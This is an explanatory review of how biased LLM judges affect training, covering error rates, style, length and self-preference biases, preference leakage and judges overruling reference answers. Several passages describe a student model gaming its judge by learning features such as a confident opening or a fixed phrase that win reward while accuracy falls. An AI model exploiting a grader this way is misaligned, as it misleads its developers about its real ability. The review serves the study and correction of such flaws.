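# Whether biased LLM judges give useful training feedback when checked against ground truth

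## How language models judge and train other models

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. Developers use judges to compare systems and to train them. In training, the grade serves as a reward, and the learning procedure makes the model being trained, called the student (or the policy in many papers), more likely to produce outputs that earn high grades. Judges have biases about facts, style and whole kinds of question, and a student trained only on a judge's grades cannot distinguish these biases from good reasons. Its grades may therefore rise without it getting better at its task. To check whether it has improved, researchers need ground truth, which is whatever people know to be correct independently of the judge, such as an answer key, a program's test results, a proof check or an expert's label.

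### What a judge does, and why developers use one

A judge receives a prompt with the question, the student's answer and grading instructions, and often returns a score. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, rates chat answers between 0 and 1. Other judges only accept or reject. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small Llama model reads the question, the true answer and the student's answer, and replies YES or NO. The researchers leave the student's reasoning out of the prompt so that it cannot bias the verdict. A judge can also read two answers and pick the better one. These formats do not always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still prefer the second in a direct comparison.

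A reference is a known correct answer that the judge sees while it grades, such as the true answer in the YES-or-NO case. A reference-free judge sees the question and the student's answer but no reference.

Developers mostly use programs to check answers when they can. *Olmo 3* describes training that uses an algebra package to compare mathematical answers with a key, runs code against test cases, and uses small functions to test whether an answer obeys instructions. No such program exists for an essay or for advice to a worried patient. Even where a key exists, a program can be too literal. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science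 questions. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives such false rejections as a reason for having a language model compare the answer with the reference instead. Developers also use language models to save money, since the alternative for open-ended answers is to pay people to read them.

### How AI feedback entered training

Before 2022 the usual method for training models on open-ended answers was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model instead of people to compare answers to harmful requests. The model read two answers and a principle from a short written list, then picked the better answer. A preference model trained on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness supplied the reward.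 The researchers, at Anthropic, called this "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, compared the two methods directly by training summarisers with each. Human raters preferred the summariser trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried training without a preference model, using an LLM's rating of each answer from 1 to 10 directly as the reward.

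Both papers measured success by human raters' preferences. That is reasonable for tone or harmlessness, but people can prefer a summary that contains an error. The results are good evidence that AI feedback can substitute for human feedback, but much weaker evidence that either is accurate.

AI feedback has since become an ordinary part of training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible, because they resist manipulation, and a trained reward model for the remaining questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, its developers dropped the conventional reward model and had the model in training grade its own answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Training improves both its grading and its answers, and needs few human annotations. Other groups use a separate judge. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation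 for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B decides whether a student model's answers meet each criterion. The DeepSeek developers describe their scoring as highly robust, but when a model grades its own answers, the same false belief can affect both the answer and the grade, so the grade will not reveal the error.

### One training step

Many of the experiments on judge errors train the student with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with one question. The student writes a group of *G* answers to it (64 in the original work), and the judge or checker gives each answer a reward *r*. The procedure then computes an advantage *A* for each answer *i*:

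$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer somewhat more likely when the student is next in the same position. If it is negative, those tokens become less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the student, and the original version also penalises drift from the starting model. Older methods needed an additional network to predict the expected reward on a question. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

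Suppose the student writes eight answers and the judge accepts two. If an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58. If the judge accepts or rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from the question. The *Olmo 3* procedure discards such groups.

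The student learns only from score differences between answers in the same group. If a judge marks every answer to history questions down by 0.2, the group average also falls by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. This bias does harm only if it is so strong that every answer gets the lowest mark, in which case the student stops learning history. A bias that separates answers to the same question, such as a preference for longer ones, directly changes the advantages.

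Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a slight preference. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.52, their advantages are −0.01 and +0.01 without the division but −1 and +1 with it, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. So when nothing else separates the answers, a slight preference for one style affects training as much as a strong one would. *Olmo 3* omits the division for the related reason that it gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

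### False acceptance, false rejection and J

A judge that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and its rate among wrong answers is the false positive rate (FPR). A false rejection is a right answer that the judge rejects, and its rate among right answers is the false negative rate (FNR). Youden's index, written J, combines the two. It is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

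$$J = (1 - \mathrm{FNR}) - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0, and a judge with a negative J favors wrong answers over correct ones.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a student is right 20% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 48 of the 80 wrong ones. So 66 answers pass, and nearly three quarters of those are wrong. J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

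The pass rate of 66% is not very informative on its own, because a judge that accepted two in three answers at random would have about the same pass rate and a J of 0. Changes in the pass rate also don't translate directly into changes in skill. If the two error rates stay fixed, the pass rate equals 60% plus 0.3 times the student's accuracy, so a student that improved from 20% to 100% accuracy would raise the pass rate only from 66% to 90%.

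But J is measured on a particular set of answers, and the judge's error rates can change as training changes those answers. When the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, J determines how fast the student learns, and a J of 0.3 means slow progress in the right direction. When the 48 false acceptances share some feature, such as a confident opening sentence, the student can learn to produce that feature. The false positive rate then rises during training, and the pass rate can approach 100% while accuracy falls to zero.

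Rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers, while LLM judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. There are exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

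### Four uses of ground truth

An experiment can use the correct answers in four ways, and each corrects something different, so saying only that it "used the correct answers" is ambiguous.

A developer can give the judge a reference answer, since comparing two texts is easier than solving the problem. In principle, this makes up for gaps in the judge's knowledge. For example, a judge that would get a solvent's boiling point wrong on its own can still detect that a response's figure differs from the reference. But the judge may still go against the reference when it conflicts with the answer the judge would have given, and it may still reward a pleasing style. The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a count that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. Many open-ended questions also have no single answer to use as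 a reference.

A hidden audit compares the judge's verdicts with ground truth that neither judge nor student ever sees. It does not change any rewards, but the people in charge can use the results to decide whether to stop the training or choose another judge. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they measured how often their AI labels matched human choices, using human preference in place of ground truth. An audit done before training can go out of date as the student changes. Gupta and Joshi report that a reference-free judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, presumably because the strong models' mistakes were harder to spot. An audit therefore has to use the student's own answers and continue during training. Checking the verdicts with other LLMs is a weaker test, because it can expose one judge's errors but not an error that all the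 judges share. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* used this test, with two further judges from other model families regrading some of the answers.

Developers can also use labels to train the judge itself, on graded examples, until its verdicts match the labels. Of the four uses, only this one could remove a bias instead of working around it, and the improvement might carry over to questions nobody has answers to. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes some judges that learn from human labels and others that learn from the output of a stronger model such as GPT-4. In the second case, the stronger model's opinions replace ground truth, and the judge may learn that model's biases along with its knowledge. In both cases, the labels cover only the kinds of answers somebody thought to collect, and a student model trained with the judge will write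 other kinds.

Finally, a developer can check some of the answers against ground truth, so that the student receives the correct reward on those and the judge's reward on the rest. If the checks are random and cover a share *c* of all answers, J rises to *c* + (1 − *c*)J. For the judge in the example, checking 20% of answers raises J from 0.3 to 0.44. Choosing which answers to check works better. Checking half of the answers the judge accepts takes 33 checks per 100 answers and raises J to 0.6, whereas 33 random checks would raise it to 0.53. The developer can also use the checked answers to estimate the judge's error rates and adjust the rewards on the unchecked ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites similar work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones and proves when the combination recovers what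 people prefer.

Partial checking has a weakness that J does not measure. Suppose the same judge always accepts answers that contain a certain phrase, and random checks cover 20% of answers. A wrong answer with the phrase still passes 80% of the time. The student, which is right one time in five, passes about 57% of the time without the phrase. It can raise its pass rate far above that by adding the phrase, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

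## Judges that favour a style or their own answers

The phrase in the last example is hypothetical, but real judges do respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this bias from ordinary error. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell how good an answer is. It is biased when something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict although the quality of the answers hasn't changed. In one of their illustrations, one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and another states the opposite and cites an impressive-sounding textbook. A judge may pick the wrong answer by mistake because it cannot compare decimals, but if it picks that answer because of the citation, it is biased.

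This definition suggests a test: hold the content of an answer constant and change one feature at a time.

### The same content in a different form

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The runs date from April to June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. The test used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, Soumik had a model produce pairs of answers that differed in one respect:

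- The style pairs had the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and in plain prose.
- The length pairs had a short answer of about 64 words and a padded version of about 178 words that added no facts.
- The position pairs had the same text twice.

The judge could pick either answer or call a tie. Soumik built all of these pairs so that a tie was the correct verdict, which is the ground truth here. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with a given feature (markdown, extra length or first position) minus the share for the other answer. An impartial judge scores 0. A judge that never calls a tie and picks markdown 88% of the time scores 0.76.

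Most of the judges strongly preferred markdown. Style bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude and 0.40 for Llama. Only GPT-4o, at 0.10, was close to neutral. The judges saw every style pair in both orders, so position cannot explain the result.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with strong preferences picked it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human choices, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%. The check is therefore convincing evidence that a judge at 97% favours markdown more than people do, but rather weak evidence for a judge at 73%. The bias also depended on the subject. Claude preferred markdown for every mathematics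 answer but had no net preference in creative writing, which suggests that part of the bias reflects a real advantage of lists and headings in technical answers, although a reward for correctness should not depend on them.

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, whereas earlier work found large position effects. However, this test used pairs of identical texts, which are the easiest to call a tie. For pairs of real answers, Soumik asked for each verdict twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, so the order (or chance) changed a fair number of verdicts even though the judges had no general preference for the first answer.

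The judges' length biases differed in direction. Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the short ones (−0.12). All five favoured longer answers when the extra length added content. When Soumik cut comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's length bias before correcting for it, because a penalty on long answers that offsets Llama's bias would worsen Claude's.

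### What debiasing improved

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Some change the prompt, for example by asking the judge to reason step by step or to score five criteria before its verdict. Others combine several verdicts, for example those given before and after reversing the order, as described above. The most successful method, here called the combined method, asks for reasoning and criterion scores in one prompt and runs that prompt in both orders.

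The main measure was agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions. A second test used 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined | MT-Bench agreement, plain prompt | MT-Bench agreement, combined | LLMBar agreement, plain prompt | LLMBar agreement, combined |
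|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The best result on MT-Bench was 71.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Part of its gain probably comes from calling more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Flash called 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. Extra ties lower the score when one answer really is better. On LLMBar, where a tie always counts as wrong, the combined method lowered Llama's score by 13 points. Step-by-step reasoning without the reversed order was safer there, and raised Claude from 74% to 87%.

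For training, the more important result is that agreement rose while the biases remained. Under the combined method, Claude's style bias went from 0.68 to 0.73, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.40 to 0.35. Four of the five judges also moved towards longer answers. Reasoning alone reduced style bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are still large preferences. Agreement and bias can rise together because most pairs in MT-Bench differ in content, and a judge can get better at judging content while style still decides the close cases. One student's answers to the same question are likely to include many close cases, so an agreement rate measured on other pairs may poorly predict what the student will learn.

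*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests two remedies on newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6. One is a warning that names the bias, and the other is a second pass in which the judge examines its first verdict. The second pass needs no ground truth, but it can correct only a bias that the judge can notice. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the judge on examples that vary the order, length and format of answers without changing their meaning. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Soumik's results give reason to check each bias separately before concluding from such a gain that training has removed it.

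### Self-preference, deserved and undeserved

Judges also tend to prefer their own answers, which is not necessarily a bias. A strong model comparing its answers with a weak model's should prefer its own most of the time, because they are better. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers therefore does not separate favouritism from quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate judges' bias towards their own answers from justified preference for them. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then used answer keys and test runs, which the judges never saw, to find the pairs in which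 exactly one answer was right.

When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. In mathematics, this was true about 97% of the time for the largest Qwen judge and 95% for the largest Llama judge. On knowledge and programming questions, it was true between 81% and 89% of the time. But Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer when it was wrong and the other model was right 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on knowledge questions. Larger models were wrong less often, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when they were.

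These figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge and a rival model disagree on 100 problems, the judge is right on 96, and it prefers its own answer every time it is right and 86% of the time it is wrong. When it prefers its own answer, that answer is right about 97% of the time. But if preferring an answer counts as accepting it, J is only 0.14 (1.00 − 0.86), so the judge is nearly useless for finding its own mistakes despite its high average accuracy.

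The 86% does not prove favouritism, though, because a judge that got a problem wrong is probably bad at judging any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and leaving the competing answer unchanged. If the judge is just as likely to choose the other model's wrong answer, authorship does not explain its choice. The paper reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

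The remaining 10.4% is unevenly spread. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, and subtracting the control left 19 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 35.5% to 0.3%. The Qwen result is based on only 50 wrong answers, but the larger Qwen models showed a similar remainder on several tasks.

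A student gets the same reward for a wrong answer whether the judge favours that answer or fails to detect the error. The cause therefore matters little for training, but it does affect the choice of remedy. A judge from another model family would avoid favouritism towards the student, but it would not help much on questions that both models get wrong. Evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own mistakes less often if they reasoned first, and least often if they were models built for long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place, and Qwen judges tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned.

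Where no answer key exists, researchers have used other judges in its place. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's verdicts with those of three other LLMs, and reports that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training data affect self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, applied a related method to 20 models. Each model answered 100 everyday questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Its self-preference is

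$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where *ρ*<sub>own</sub> is how often the model chose its own answer in both orders, and *ρ*<sub>other</sub> is how often it chose a preselected answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a *β* close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43% (*β* = 0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, choosing its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42% (*β* = −0.229). Models that judged well were often biased too. Of the thirteen that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores were far apart, only three had a *β* within 0.08 of zero.

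These results show that self-preference is not universal, but they are weaker evidence than the results with answer keys, because "equally good" here means that two LLMs gave similar scores. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equally good. A style preference can also look like self-preference after the subtraction, although Yang and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes general preferences for style or length. If a judge favours bullet points and uses them in its own answers, the preference helps those answers every time, but it largely cancels out across pairs that other models wrote, since either answer may have bullet points.

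One proposed remedy for self-preference is to have the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then select the answer that wins on most criteria. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models with a strong bias. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

### Examples that make a judge lenient

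A judge's leniency can also come from its instructions. Developers often put a few graded examples into the judge's prompt, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of yes and no verdicts in those examples matters. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a model's answers to questions about videos with reference answers. Its prompt had four examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict "yes", while the answers it graded stayed the same. For 200 answers from each of two datasets, two people supplied the correct verdicts, and another LLM settled their disagreements.

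On the NExT-QA dataset, human raters accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55.0% and 55.5% with two balanced sets of examples, and 58.0% when three of the four examples were "no". When three of the four were "yes", it accepted 86.0%, 29.5 points above the human rate. On the second dataset, MSVD-QA, the judge's acceptance rate was 19.5 points above the human rate with the mostly "yes" examples, and the mostly "no" examples again did not lower the judge's rate.

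With the mostly-yes examples on NExT-QA, the judge made 66 false acceptances and 7 false rejections, for a J of about 0.18. With the two balanced sets, J was about 0.17 and 0.30. The extra acceptances therefore made the answers look better without making the judge any better at telling right from wrong. With balanced examples, the judge still made some 70 to 80 errors in 200 verdicts, even though it had a reference answer. It matched the human acceptance rate because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out.

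Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "no" examples first have to cancel that lean. They may be right, but the balanced judge's acceptance rate shows no obvious lean. The experiment also had only one set of examples for each skew, and the mostly-yes set had a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example give some support for the effect, since acceptance rates were 5 to 7 points higher with a "yes" example than with a "no" example, including in a set with the usual mix of question types. It seems fairly safe to conclude that too many "yes" examples can inflate scores, but the finding that "no" examples have no effect holds only for the mild skew tested here.

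### Preference leakage

A judge can favour another model's answers because the two models are related. Developers often train a student to imitate answers that a stronger model wrote, then use that model, or a closely related one, as the judge. The student picks up habits of the model it imitates, and the judge rewards them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

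In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, once with Mistral-7B and once with Qwen-2.5-14B as the small model. The resulting students then competed in pairs, and the models that had written the training answers acted as judges. Let *W*<sub>own</sub> be a student's win rate according to the judge whose answers it learned from, and *W*<sub>other</sub> its win rate according to the judge related to its opponent. The formula for leakage then simplifies to

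$$\text{leakage} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{other}}}{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}$$

averaged over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time according to its own judge and 40% according to the other, leakage is 20%.

Across two sets of test questions, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Between Llama and Gemini it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not inevitable. Leakage was weaker when the judges were less closely related to the models that supplied the training data. In the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, it was 8.9% when close relatives (GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) replaced the original judges, and 2.8% when more distant members of the same families (GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) did. Leakage also grew with the share of training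 data that came from the related model, and there was no safe threshold.

The figures above are for students that copied answers. When students instead learned from the models' preferences between pairs of answers, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Learning from a judge's grades is more like this second method, so leakage may happen mainly through imitation, although the comparison covers only one pair of models and one type of student.

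The judges did not seem to recognise their students, and did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. But the answers did carry traces of their origin, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Style and format appear to be important traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect.

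All of these figures compare one judge with another, so they cannot show which judge is closer to the truth. To test debiasing methods, Li and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that people had labelled, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student than wrongly favoured the other model. The difference was 17.8 before debiasing, where 0 would mean no favouritism. It was 18.3 with a changed prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. One automatic method of adjusting the scores raised it to 20.7. Only one method reduced it by much, to 7.3, by estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and then correcting its scores.

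## Answer keys that contradict what the judge believes

Showing a judge the correct answer is a more direct remedy than changing its prompt or adjusting its scores, but it works only if the judge follows the reference even when it contradicts the judge's belief. A judge's belief here means the answer it gives when asked the question without a reference.

### What a reference adds

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps an LLM judge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, taking about an hour per question, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the remaining answers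 as correct or incorrect, first without a reference, then with their own answer as the reference, and then with a human-written one.

People had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. They measured the judges' agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

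| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they could not answer, judges without a reference did little better than chance. The human reference raised agreement for every judge, both on questions the judge could answer and on those it could not, with by far the largest gains on the latter. With a reference, Qwen 2.5-7B sometimes judged better than the larger GPT-4o did without one. A judge's own answer worked poorly as a reference. With it, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it could not answer was 0.13, slightly lower than with no reference.

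The gap between questions a judge can answer and those it can't may overstate how much the judge's own knowledge matters. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied eleven judges without references and found that most lean towards accepting answers. The questions a judge can answer also tend to be easier, so other models get them right too, and a lenient judge grades them accurately whatever it knows. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. This confounding does not affect the benefit of the human reference, because the judges graded the same answers with and without it.

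The reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the references GPT-4 wrote for the 40 MT-Bench questions. They corrected these and also wrote deliberately wrong references that kept the original style but changed the final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people gave 0.61, so checking a model's answers may be nearly as good as writing new ones.

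A judge that always followed the wrong references would reject nearly every answer and have a kappa of about 0. The judges scored 0.21 because they sometimes accepted right answers anyway. Most of these cases were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the answer agreed with the reference when it did not. In a few, the judge said the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly.

### The swapped-reference experiment

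Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested systematically whether judges overrule a reference. They took questions from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). For each question they had the original reference and a false one to swap in, and a model wrote a one-sentence answer to match each. This gives four pairings. One of the questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*:

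| Reference shown to the judge | Answer to grade | Verdict the instructions require |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | Correct |

The prompt tells the judge to grade against the reference, so the required verdict depends only on whether the two match. Let ACC<sub>original</sub> be the judge's accuracy over the first two pairings and ACC<sub>swapped</sub> its accuracy over the last two. The measure of interest is the difference:

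$$\text{accuracy gap} = \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0.

The false references were of two main kinds. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. One gave the number of University of California campuses as 126 instead of 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers, instead of volcanoes as in the original answer. Of the plausible swaps, the researchers kept only those that all thirteen judges considered false. They checked the swaps and the generated answers by hand.

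The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. Two of the Qwen models were "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. In the random-swap tests, every judge was at least 92% accurate with the original references. With the swapped ones, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on SciQ, where a coin flip would score 50%. Eleven of the thirteen judges lost between 40 and 60 points on that dataset. The exceptions were GPT-5, which fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, which fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. The ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

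The gaps were smaller elsewhere. Under random swaps, GPT-4o lost 37.3 points on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA, while GPT-5 lost 0.4 to 2.8 points across the four datasets. Plausible swaps caused smaller losses, though GPT-4o still lost 22.0 points on SciQ and 8.4 to 13.0 on the others. Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open, for instance, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23.7.

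Quite different behaviours can produce an accuracy near 50%. The next table shows the two pairings with a swapped reference separately, for random swaps on SciQ. For J, an answer in this table counts as right if it matches the reference the judge saw.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference | Accepts the true answer that contradicts it | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.91 |
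| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 94.4% | 25.4% | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7% | 76.0% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | −0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | −0.30 |

GPT-4o usually rejected both the answer that matched the reference and the true answer, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. If it had simply replaced the reference with its own belief, it would have accepted the true answer. A student trained with such a judge would get few rewards on these questions, and those few would be unrelated to the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to overruling the reference, and would have rewarded the student more often for contradicting it than for matching it. The small thinking model accepted nearly any answer that agreed with either the reference or the truth.

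Some judges fail to follow a reference even when nobody has tampered with it. An earlier study by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), also called *Judging the Judges*, found that many judges sometimes rejected an answer that repeated the reference word for word.

### How firmly the judge believes

Lee and colleagues ran a control to test whether the judges' beliefs caused the accuracy gap. They collected the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared. This rules out the explanation that judges cannot handle an unusual reference or the format of the task.

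But in the control, it was the original reference that contradicted the judge. If any contradiction were enough to mislead a judge, accuracy should have been lower with the original references than with the swapped ones, and it was about the same. This may be because a judge's belief is weak on questions it gets wrong, or because some of the pairs hardly conflict. For example, one question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

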